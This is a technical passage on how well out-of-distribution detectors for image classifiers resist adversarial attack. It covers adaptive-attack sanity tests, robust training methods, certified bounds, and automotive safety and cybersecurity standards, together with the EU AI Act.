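When a defense includes a detector, an input evades the defense only if it is misclassified and not flagged. The tester therefore redraws the planted points until the detector flags none of them, and leaves the detector unchanged. But if the detector flags almost nothing near x, an attack that ignores it would pass, so the tester also runs an inverted test. This test plants points that the detector flags, and the attack must find an input that is both misclassified and flagged. An attack that can steer the detector's score in either direction should pass both tests, while one that ignores the detector will usually fail at least one.

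Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, three of which were detectors. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the defences behind these failed evaluations, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two.

One of these two was a detector whose developers had reported 99% accuracy under attack. Their attack ignored the detector and found only 26% of the planted examples in the regular test and 63% in the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an attack that also matched the features of an ordinary image. The new attack found 99% of the planted examples and reduced the accuracy to below 12% at a false alarm rate of 5%. The original attack on the other defence, which had no detector, found 4% of the planted examples because a coding error left part of the network in training mode. Correcting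 the error and using 75 steps instead of 20 raised the score to 100% and reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from 60% to at most 1%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack worked but its developers had used it wrongly, pushing each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one. When the network was already wrong, the attack could correct its mistake. The planted test can't reveal this error because the modified network always starts with the right answer.

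In the other case, the test was too easy. Random sampling found a planted example for more than 75% of the images, so even a poor attack could pass. The difficulty depends on choices such as how close the new class boundary lies to the planted points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random sampling does much worse. A developer who wants to pass has an incentive to make the test too easy, so a report should give the success rates of both random sampling and the attack.

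Failing the test matters only when the attack has also failed against the real defence. Four of the improved attacks in the study broke their targets but still scored below 95%, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist. Passing is necessary for a robustness claim to be believable, but it is not sufficient, because real evading inputs may be much rarer than the planted ones. The standard test also assumes that the network computes its logits from the features in a single linear layer. This is true of most classifiers, but others, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, need a modified test.

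## What robust training and certificates can guarantee

Even a carefully checked attack can miss some inputs that evade the detector. Developers can respond by training the detector on attacked inputs, which should make evading inputs rarer or harder to find. They can also try to prove that no change within a stated budget can alter the result. Such a proof is called a certificate, and training alone doesn't provide one.

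For OOD detectors, researchers sometimes report both kinds of evidence as an AUROC. The attacked AUROC is measured on the worst altered inputs the tester found, and the guaranteed AUROC is calculated from a proven limit on how far the score can move. The true worst case is no higher than the attacked AUROC and no lower than the guaranteed one. A detector without a proof has a guaranteed AUROC of zero.

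A detection score measured under attack can be far too high if the attack is too weak. ATOM, the robustly trained detector covered earlier, was reported to have almost perfect detection at a budget of 8/255. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked the same CIFAR-10 network more strongly at a budget of only 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Its AUROC fell to between 9% and 40% on four unfamiliar datasets.

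### Training on attacked inputs

ALOE, another earlier detector, trains a classifier on attacked versions of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Both matter because an attacker could, for example, make the system accept a mailbox as a stop sign or reject a real stop sign as unfamiliar (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*).

The training loss has one term for each kind of image:

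average over familiar x of [ −log p_y(x′) ] + λ · average over unfamiliar x of [ −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ(x′) ]

Here x′ is the version of x, altered within the budget, that makes the term largest. PGD searches for it at every training step, and the developer then adjusts the network to reduce the loss. The first term is low when the network gives familiar images the right label, and the second is low when it spreads probability evenly across the classes for unfamiliar ones. With ten classes, an even output gives a second term of 2.30, and an output with 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others gives 4.15. The unfamiliar training images come from a large web collection, because nobody knows in advance what inputs the system will receive in use.

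Chen and colleagues got worse results when they left the unfamiliar images out of training or included them without attacking them. But they measured ALOE's gains at a perturbation budget of 1/255, and it did much worse when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked it at 8/255.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed a detector of their own, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD). They took a classifier trained to resist attack, removed its last layer, and used the rest to turn images into feature vectors. A small second network, the discriminator, learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar features. It trains on three sources:

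- attacked familiar images
- attacked photographs of food, as real examples of unfamiliar images
- artificial features from a generator network that tries to fool the discriminator

The generator's features need no further attack because the generator already makes them as deceptive as it can. In a test, the results got worse when these features were attacked as well.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and an attack budget of 8/255, ATD had an AUROC of 94.3% without an attack, 86.2% when the attacker altered only the unfamiliar images, and 69.3% when the attacker altered both sets. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced ATD's robust features with those of an ordinary classifier, the 69.3% fell to 2.9%.

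### AROS and stability

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2025) reports much better results for a detector called AROS. AROS also starts from the features of an adversarially trained classifier, but it needs no unfamiliar images. Instead, it fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features and uses unlikely points from these distributions as artificial unfamiliar examples.

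The features then become the starting point z(0) of a differential equation, dz/dt = h(z), where h is a trained network. Training pushes h towards having stable resting points, with familiar and unfamiliar features settling at different ones. In one dimension, a suitable equation is

dz/dt = −2(z − z*)

where z* is the resting point. The distance to z* shrinks by a factor of exp(−2t). AROS runs its equation until t = 5, by which time a disturbance of 0.1 in this example would have shrunk to about 0.0000045. A final layer computes the probability that the input is unfamiliar.

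The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. The attacker altered images from both datasets, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Detector | No attack | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ALOE | 78.8% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 11.5% |
| ATD | 82.0% | 37.1% | 36.2% | 34.8% |
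| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 78.9% | 76.4% |

ATD does far worse here than the 69.3% its developers reported, at least partly because the unfamiliar data are harder. The 69.3% is an average over eight datasets, including handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs.

At a false alarm rate of 5%, AROS missed 39% of the unfamiliar images without an attack and 45% under a PGD attack, so the attack caused few additional misses. This robustness came with weaker detection when there was no attack. Averaged over 15 pairs of datasets, AROS had an AUROC of 82.0% without an attack, compared with 91% to 93% for the best unprotected detectors. Under attack, its AUROC fell to 74.0% and theirs to about 2%.

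AROS draws on theorems about stability, but it doesn't come with a certificate. Under the theorems, a disturbance dies away if it starts close enough to a resting point, but they don't specify how close. The training loss encourages the conditions for stability on the training data but can't ensure them for a new image. The attacker also changes the pixels, and the feature extractor may turn a small change there into a large change in the features. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the adversarially trained extractor with an ordinary one, the AUROC under PGD fell from 80.1% to 56.7%.

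The attack results may also overstate AROS's robustness, because an equation that shrinks disturbances shrinks gradients by the same factor, which can leave PGD with little to follow. It is somewhat reassuring that AutoAttack, which normally includes a gradient-free search, lowered AROS's AUROC by only another 1.2 points. But all the figures in the table come from AROS's developers, and ATOM's own figures looked even better before outsiders tested it. An independent team's attack designed around the differential equation would provide much stronger evidence.

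### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is a simple way to prove a limit on a network's output. The developer starts with a range for each pixel, from x − ε to x + ε, and works out the range of every internal value, layer by layer. For an upper limit, each positive weight multiplies the top of its input's range and each negative weight multiplies the bottom. For a lower limit, the top and bottom are swapped.

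Suppose two inputs a and b have values of 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. If the first layer computes a + b and a − b, their ranges are 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5. If the next layer subtracts the second value from the first, the method computes a range of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But the result equals 2b, which can only vary from 0.2 to 0.6. The computed interval is correct but too wide because the method ignores that both values depend on the same a. This widening builds up from layer to layer, so the bounds are useless for most networks that weren't trained with them in mind.

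Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used these intervals to limit the top softmax probability near an unfamiliar image. Let Dₖⱼ be the proven upper limit on fₖ − fⱼ, the difference between two logits. Then for every x′ within the budget,

top probability ≤ maxₖ [ 1 / Σⱼ exp(−Dₖⱼ) ]

If no allowed change to an image can make one logit exceed another by more than 1, a ten-class network's top probability for that image is at most 1 / (1 + 9 · exp(−1)), or 23%. A detector that flags any top probability below 50% would therefore flag every allowed alteration of the image. The GOOD method trains the network to lower this limit on a large collection of unfamiliar images. For one picture of a chimpanzee, the top probability provably stays at or below 22.7% under any L∞ change of up to 0.01.

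Applying the limit to every training outlier hurt ordinary detection on CIFAR-10, because some of the outliers were pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also trained versions that applied it only to the easiest outliers, such as the easiest 80%.

Meinke and colleagues later moved the proof to a separate, smaller network. Their system, ProoD, has an ordinary classifier and a discriminator that estimates the probability q(x) that the input is familiar. It combines them as

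pᵢ(x) = q(x) · cᵢ(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

where cᵢ(x) is the classifier's probability for class i. Since cᵢ can't exceed 1, a proven limit on q is enough. With ten classes and a proof that q stays below 0.2, no class can get a probability above 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, whatever the attacker does to the classifier. The classifier can therefore be as large and accurate as the developer likes.

The next table compares these methods on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. All four networks used the same set of training outliers. The attacker altered only the unfamiliar images, with a budget of 0.01. Outlier exposure trains on unfamiliar images without attacking them.

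| Method | Classifier accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 96.1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| GOOD, easiest 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 87.2% | 63.9% | 42.5% |
| GOOD, all outliers | 90.1% | 70.7% | 55.0% | 54.5% |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 96.0% | 43.9% | 41.9% |

ProoD loses almost no performance on ordinary data. Its score under attack is only two points above its guaranteed minimum, so a stronger attack could do little further damage. Its discriminator took about 16 hours to train on one graphics card. A developer can add a discriminator to an existing classifier without retraining it, but the guarantee is then slightly weaker.

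The guaranteed figures themselves are low, though, and a guaranteed AUROC is hard to turn into a guaranteed detection rate. If a detector catches a share R of attacked inputs at a false alarm rate α, the area under its curve is at most α · R + (1 − α), so

R ≥ (AUROC − (1 − α)) / α

A guaranteed AUROC limits the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate only if it is above 95%. Meinke and colleagues calculated the guaranteed miss rate directly and found that ProoD had no useful guarantee at this false alarm rate on most of their datasets.

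The guarantee can be much stronger on an easier task. With house numbers as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar data, GOOD had a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% at a budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. By the inequality, it must catch at least 62% of those photographs at a 5% false alarm rate, however the attacker alters them within the budget. The network's accuracy on house numbers was 96.3%, slightly higher than with ordinary training. House numbers are a narrow category, easy to tell from photographs of animals and vehicles. Such a certificate could be useful in an application with similarly uniform inputs.

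### Median smoothing

To certify a limit, smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and combines the network's outputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that this works with any unmodified classifier, because the certificate depends only on the outputs for the noisy copies. For a detector, the natural way to combine the outputs is to take the median score. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) developed this version for locating objects in images.

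Let the noise in each pixel value be normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and let the attacker make a change of L2 size at most ε. The median score after the change then lies between two percentiles of the scores before it:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.125, the ratio ε/σ is 0.5. Φ(−0.5) is 30.9% and Φ(0.5) is 69.1%, so the new median must lie between the 30.9th and 69.1th percentiles of the original scores.

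The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the input, and the attacker's change moves the whole cloud by half a standard deviation. Before the move, 69.1% of the cloud lies in the region where the score is at or below its 69.1th percentile. The attacker wants as little of the moved cloud as possible to land in that region. In the worst case, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. To hold 69.1% of the original cloud, it must extend half a standard deviation beyond the centre. The move then puts the centre on the boundary, so the region still holds 50% of the cloud. At least half of the new scores are therefore no higher than the old 69.1th percentile, so the new median can't exceed it. The same argument in reverse gives the lower limit.

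Suppose the smoothed detector flags an image when the median score of its noisy copies is 5 or more. If an unfamiliar image has a median of 6.4 and a 30.9th percentile of 5.6, no change of L2 size 0.125 can make the detector accept it, because the 30.9th percentile is above 5. For a change of size 0.25, the relevant percentile is the 15.9th. If that is 4.8, the certificate doesn't cover the larger change, although there may be no attack that works.

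In practice, the system has to estimate the percentiles from a limited number of copies and leave a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 copies, it could use roughly the 274th and 726th lowest scores to be 99% sure of each limit. With 25 copies, the upper limit would be the 23rd lowest score, which is often too high to be useful. The certificate therefore needs many runs of the network for every input.

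The certified changes are also small. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by just 1/255 gives an L2 size of 0.22, and the usual limit of 8/255 allows L2 changes about seven times the noise level in the example. For changes that large, the relevant percentile would correspond to fewer than one copy in a hundred billion. More noise would help, but it also obscures the image.

### A smoothed detector without a certificate

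*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses the same median in a detector called ROSS. ROSS also measures how much the scores vary among the noisy copies, since unfamiliar images tend to have less stable scores. An image that already looks familiar gets a bonus if its scores are stable. The certificate above covers the median but not this bonus, and Stoica and colleagues report test results instead of guarantees.

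These are the results for one version of ROSS on CIFAR-10 at different noise levels. The attacker tried to make unfamiliar images look familiar.

| Noise σ | AUROC, no attack | AUROC at 4/255 | AUROC at 8/255 | Missed at 8/255, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 55.7% | 18.9% | 95.7% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 66.7% | 43.9% | 85.4% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 71.6% | 54.3% | 88.1% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.2% | 50.5% | 83.9% |

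Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 for ROSS. Under attacks of size 8/255, ROSS had an AUROC of 54.3%, compared with 3.5% for the unsmoothed detector, but it still missed 88% of attacked images. At the worked example's noise level of 0.25, ROSS was barely better than guessing even without an attack. These networks had not been trained on noisy images, and such training would probably reduce the loss in detection performance.

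The computing cost was small. With 25 copies processed together on a consumer graphics card, an image took 11.4 milliseconds instead of 9.6.

The attack in the table targeted the original score and ignored the smoothing. Stoica and colleagues argue that this is the more precise target at low noise levels. They also attacked ROSS directly, using five copies at 4/255, and the AUROC was about three points higher than under the simpler attack. This is one of the signs of a weak attack described earlier, so the figures for ROSS may still be too optimistic.

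### Certificates against unflagged errors

The OOD certificates above limit attacks on unfamiliar inputs. A different proof is needed for attacks that start from a familiar input and try to cause an error the detector doesn't flag.

One option is to certify the classifier by smoothing. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that the network gives most often to the noisy copies. *Position* (2025) gives the certified L2 radius as

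r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where p_A is a lower limit on the share of copies that get the most common label and p_B is an upper limit on the share for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 84% and p_B = 16%, the radius is about 0.25. If the label is right, no change within that radius can cause an error, and a detector isn't needed.

A certified detector has to meet a weaker requirement than a certified classifier, because it may flag an altered input instead of labelling it correctly. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained a classifier with an extra "flagged" class and used interval bounds to prove, for a given image, that no allowed change could give a wrong class the largest output. Their certificates held for about 37% of CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ budget of 8/255, so the joint evasion rate on that test set is at most about 63% for any attack within that budget.

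This is a weak guarantee, but few other detectors have any proven limit on the joint evasion rate. The RobustBench record at the same budget is 73.71%, so an analyst has to choose between a modest figure that is proven and a much better one that has only been tested. Detection is easier than classification by at most a factor of two in the budget, so certified detectors are unlikely to improve much without similar progress on classifiers.

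Robust conformal prediction gives another kind of limit. Ordinary conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. It uses a score r(x, y) that measures how badly label y fits input x. The developer computes this score for the correct label of each example in a calibration set. With 999 examples and a target error rate of 10%, the threshold t is the 900th lowest score. For a new input, the system outputs every label with r(x, y) ≤ t. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time on average.

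An attacker can break this promise by raising the right label's score. The robust version therefore includes a label if any input within the budget would have justified it:

C(x′) = all labels y for which r(z, y) ≤ t for some z within ε of x′

The original input x is one of the possible values of z, so if the set for x contains the right label, the set for x′ does too. The system can't try every z, but it can use smoothing or interval bounds to find a lower limit on the score. The set may then include extra labels.

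This limits unflagged errors. Suppose the system flags every input whose set doesn't contain exactly one label. An unflagged error then requires a set whose only label is wrong, which means the set leaves out the right one. Sets leave out the right label at most 10% of the time, so the joint evasion rate is at most 10%.

However, nothing limits the false alarm rate. If the bounds are loose, most ordinary inputs will get several labels, and the system will flag nearly everything. A developer should therefore report how often the set contains a single label on ordinary data. The 10% is also an average over randomly chosen starting inputs. An attacker who can pick the starting input may choose one that the method already gets wrong.

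### Attacks outside the certificate

A certificate covers only changes within its budget, under the measure of size it uses. The full title of the 2025 position paper states that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security". A physical patch, for example, can far exceed the budget. A 5 × 5 square on a CIFAR-10 image contains 75 colour values. If an attacker can change each by up to 1, the change can reach an L2 size of 8.7, about 70 times the budget in the smoothing example. Its L∞ size can reach 1, which is 100 times the budget that GOOD and ProoD used on CIFAR-10. A developer who expects stickers in the scene needs a certificate designed for patches.

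Certificates for unfamiliar objects are also limited because each one covers only the neighbourhood of a particular image. If the detector already accepts a new kind of object without an attack, there is nothing to certify. Guaranteed AUROC is averaged over the unfamiliar datasets in the test and can vary a lot between them. For one version of ProoD on CIFAR-10, it was 58.3% for photographs of classrooms, 46.1% for CIFAR-100 and 38.2% for smooth random patterns. The proof holds for each tested image, but further tests are needed to find out whether similar guarantees would hold for other unknown objects.

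## How standards and law separate accident from attack

Tests and certificates cover only the attacks that someone decided to include. In regulated industries, standards and laws shape that decision by dividing the causes of harm among different analyses. The car industry has the most developed division, with separate documents for faults, for systems that work as designed but not well enough, and for deliberate attacks.

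| Document | Causes of harm it covers | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Only the interface with cybersecurity work |
| ISO 21448 | Poor performance without a fault | Excluded |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components | Not mentioned in its scope |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on vehicle electronics | Main subject |
| UN Regulation 155 | Attacks on vehicles | Main subject, and legally binding |

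### Faults and poor performance

The functional safety standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) reports that the 2018 edition added cybersecurity only to a limited extent, by covering its interface with functional safety. A network that misreads an altered road sign hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense, since the hardware works and the software runs as written.

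ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example because a perception system can't handle the scene well enough. This includes hazards from accidental OOD inputs, which *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) places among the unknown unsafe scenarios that developers must reduce until the remaining risk is acceptable. A detector's results on natural unfamiliar images are therefore normal evidence for this standard. The 2022 edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

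The boundary therefore depends on intention, even when the physical effect is the same. If the repeated stripes of an ordinary fence mislead a stereo camera, the error falls under ISO 21448. If someone projects such stripes onto a vehicle to make the car behind it brake, the error results from a cybersecurity threat and falls outside the standard.

Standards separate accidents from attacks for a good reason. A hazard analysis under ISO 26262 rates severity, exposure and controllability, where exposure means how often the vehicle is in a situation in which the failure would be dangerous. Past driving data can support that estimate for accidents, but an attacker can create the situation on purpose. *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) recommends using the two safety standards together with ISO/SAE 21434, so that each covers its own causes of harm. This works as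 long as each cause has a team responsible for it.

### AI components

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts the two safety standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, not a full standard. Its scope covers "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" and doesn't mention attacks. According to its introduction, the guidance also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, so it covers a learned detector as well as the network it monitors.

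An annex in ISO's August 2024 draft has headings for out-of-distribution data, uncertainty quantification, robust learning and monitoring of multiple scores. It has none for attacks, though robust learning can include training on attacked inputs. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) also lists robustness testing among the measures that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends. A safety team may therefore have some results on adversarial examples. But if the scope is limited to errors, the team has little reason to test attacks optimised against the detector.

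The specification also leaves hazard analysis to earlier work on the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the specification assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into performance targets for the AI component, such as error rates. If that work left out attacks, the targets are averages over ordinary driving, and a detector can meet them even if its joint evasion rate is close to 100%.

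ANSI/UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, goes further by explicitly identifying adversarial vulnerabilities and requiring rigorous justification of safety claims, according to Pavlitska and colleagues. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 may change, since ISO lists both as due for revision.

### What the cybersecurity rules require

*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) starts from assets, meaning anything of value that an attack could compromise. A threat scenario is a potential cause of such a compromise, and an attack path is the set of deliberate actions that would bring it about. The standard expresses risk as a combination of attack feasibility and impact.

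A sticker on a road sign fits these definitions. The asset is the network's output, the property to protect is its integrity, and the possible damage is a collision. The attack path is designing, printing and placing the sticker. The network's sensitivity to small changes fits the standard's definition of a weakness, a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". The standard does not cover systems outside the vehicle, but the camera and the network that read the sign are part of the vehicle. The definitions do not require the attacker to break into anything.

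But the standard is voluntary and doesn't prescribe specific technology. Whether the analysis includes the sticker depends largely on someone on the security team thinking of it.

UN Regulation 155 is binding and, according to a timeline by the security company NCC Group (2025), has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" for each vehicle type. The approval authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer hasn't considered every threat listed in Annex 5.

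Most of the listed threats involve servers, messages, software updates and physical ports. The closest match to a printed pattern is the manipulation of information that a sensor collects. The annex's example is a magnet used to tamper with a sensor on the gearbox. The mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not stop someone from putting up a poster beside the road. Under external connectivity, the list also includes interference with sensors, but the mitigation is to secure systems with remote access.

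However, the regulation also requires a manufacturer to consider "any other relevant risk" beyond those listed, and to find another mitigation when the listed one isn't sufficient. Stickers on road signs are a well-known attack. *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) uses them to show that attackers no longer need direct access to a vehicle. A manufacturer that relies on cameras to read signs would find it hard to argue that this risk isn't relevant.

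The regulation also sets demanding conditions for a detector that a manufacturer presents as a security measure. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset "or mitigation", so a weakness that lets attackers evade the detector is itself a vulnerability. Before approval, the manufacturer must test whether its security measures are effective, and it must confirm at least once a year that they still are. A test on natural images can't establish that a detector is effective as a security measure. A newly published attack on the same type of detector would be a reason to test again.

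### Rating how feasible an attack is

ISO/SAE 21434 defines attack feasibility as the ease of successfully carrying out an attack path. A common rating method, taken from IT security evaluation, uses five factors. The table applies them to a printed pattern designed to fool a network and evade its detector.

| Factor | Question | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does the attack take to prepare? | Possibly months for the first design, minutes for a copy |
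| Expertise | How skilled must the attacker be? | An expert to design it, anyone to put it up |
| Knowledge | How much non-public information is needed? | Possibly little, if a substitute model is available |
| Access | How easily can the attacker reach the target? | Very easily in a public street |
| Equipment | What tools are needed? | A computer and a printer |

The more an attack demands on these factors, the less feasible it is. The team combines the answers into a feasibility rating, such as low, medium or high, and combines that with the impact to get a risk level. In one of Pavlitska and colleagues' examples, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road. They rated the impact high and the feasibility medium, because the attacker needs to get physically close, and rated the resulting risk high.

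Feasibility ratings depend heavily on who the attacker is. Inventing the pattern takes time and expertise but downloading it takes almost none, so a team that rates only the inventor will underestimate feasibility once the pattern is public. AI agents also reduce the expertise needed, so a rating made at the start of a vehicle's development may be out of date by the time it is on the road.

A feasibility rating measures how easy an attack is, not how probable it is. An easy attack can be rare because few people have a reason to try it, and a difficult one can become common after someone shares the tools. Multiplying the rating by a detector's miss rate therefore makes no sense. A detector can lower the rating only by making the attack harder for someone who takes the detector into account. Its detection rate on natural images is not one of the five factors used to set the rating.

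A low rating can also reduce outside scrutiny. Under Regulation 155, approval authorities test a sample of the manufacturer's security measures, focusing on risks that the manufacturer itself rated as high. If the manufacturer rates a printed pattern as barely feasible, the authority may never test it.

A planned addition to ISO/SAE 21434 would make the intended level of protection more explicit. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) describes a draft that lets a team set a targeted attack feasibility and compare it with the current one. Each cybersecurity goal also gets an assurance level, based on the impact and the attack vector, and this level justifies how broad and deep the development work should be. Each component must meet the highest level among the requirements allocated to it. A perception network and its detector would get a high level only if someone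 had written a goal that applies to them.

### The EU AI Act and NIST

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. A detector is therefore one acceptable kind of measure, but the article doesn't specify which attackers the detector must withstand or how many attacks it may miss.

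*prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, may help with this. According to the iTeh Standards summary, it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately addresses a given vulnerability. If those criteria don't require testing with adaptive attacks, a developer could satisfy them with a detector that works only against attackers who don't try to evade it.

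As of December 2026, Article 15 doesn't yet apply. Many high-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as many of those used for biometric identification
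- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates

According to the summary of the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place first.

Even after these dates, Article 15 will affect cars only indirectly. The AI Act leaves vehicles under their own approval laws and requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new rules under those laws. Wooderson and colleagues reported in 2025 that the UN body responsible for vehicle rules was discussing possible regulation of AI in vehicles, but that the content and timing of any such regulation were unclear. For now, Regulation 155 is the more immediate legal requirement for a manufacturer dealing with adversarial road signs.

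*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives safety and security teams common terms for what they are trying to prevent, but it is not binding. When NIST announced the previous edition, its example of an "evasion" attack was misleading road markings that could send a driverless car into oncoming traffic without the attacker touching the car's software. NIST also warned in the announcement that developers have "no foolproof defense" against attacks on AI systems.

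### A pattern that passes through both analyses

Suppose someone designs a pattern that makes a car's network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign without triggering the detector, and puts it on a stop sign in the street.

The safety team tested the system on natural driving data. The network misreads one sign in 1,000, and the detector misses 10% of those errors, so the estimated rate of unflagged errors is one in 10,000 signs, which meets the target. The team left out hostile patterns because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

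The security team has protected the car's control units, wireless links, software updates and diagnostic port. These are the usual focus of component security, which GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) contrasts with AI security. Component security aims to prevent unauthorised access and manipulation, such as code injection and network intrusion, while AI security also has to deal with crafted inputs. None of the team's protections reacts to the pattern, because the camera is genuine, its data reach the network unaltered, and nobody has gained access to the car.

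The security team may also notice the problem but assume that the detector handles it, because the safety documents list the detector as tested. Each team then relies on the other, and nobody has measured the joint evasion rate.

If one sign in 1,000 carried such a pattern and the pattern always worked, unflagged errors would rise from one in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. The safety team's measurements on natural data would still be correct. In practice, an attacker might alter only one sign, which would hardly change the average, but every car with the same network and detector could make the same mistake there. The safety analysis may have assumed instead that errors would be scattered across many cars and places.

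Pavlitska and colleagues argue more generally that neither safety nor security analysis alone fully addresses such failures, and they propose a joint workflow. They base this on the standards and worked examples, not on an audit of manufacturers, so it doesn't establish how often real projects leave this gap. Outsiders can't easily check either, because manufacturers can give approval authorities sensitive design information in confidence. The authorities are better placed to catch the problem. Regulation 155 requires them to have staff who understand automotive risk assessment, and its examples of relevant knowledge include ISO 26262 and the predecessor of ISO 21448 as well as ISO/SAE 21434.

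## Deciding how much detection credit to give

In that example, neither team measured how well the detector detects hostile patterns, because their analyses had no row for such patterns. An analyst can add one by splitting each of the network's failure modes into two rows, one for natural causes and one for attacks. Each row needs its own measured detection rate, and a good rate for natural causes does not justify any detection credit for attacks.

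### Two rows for each failure mode

For a failure mode such as "the network misreads a stop sign", the analyst

1. lists accidental causes in the natural row, such as glare or dirt, and enters how often the error happens and what share of these errors the detector flags at its deployed threshold
2. describes the attacker's knowledge, access and perturbation budget in the attacked row, and adds another row if a second attacker would need a different test
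3. sets the detection credit in each attacked row to zero, and raises it only for protection that survived a well-checked adaptive test or that a certificate guarantees
4. adds a row for false flags that an attacker causes on purpose
5. notes which changes would make each row out of date

The natural row needs data from where the system will be used. Gursoy and Mansard, for example, assume that TriScore's calibration images represent the ordinary images it will receive in use. They also assume that flipping or cropping an image leaves its label unchanged, and warn that this can fail for digits and readable text. Road signs often contain both, so TriScore's results on ImageNet photographs would be weak evidence for a sign reader even without an attacker. The sample also has to be large enough. If a detector flags 90 of 100 natural errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be between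 about 82% and 95%.

For the attacked row, the analyst can compare the best attack's success with and without the detector:

credit = 1 − J(ε, α) / J₀(ε)

J₀ is the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool the network when there is no detector, and J is the joint evasion rate with the detector. If these are 90% and 72%, the credit is 1 − 72/90 = 20%. The share of errors caused by attacks that the detector flags would be a poor substitute, because attackers with their own copy of the system can discard every flagged attempt before attacking the real one.

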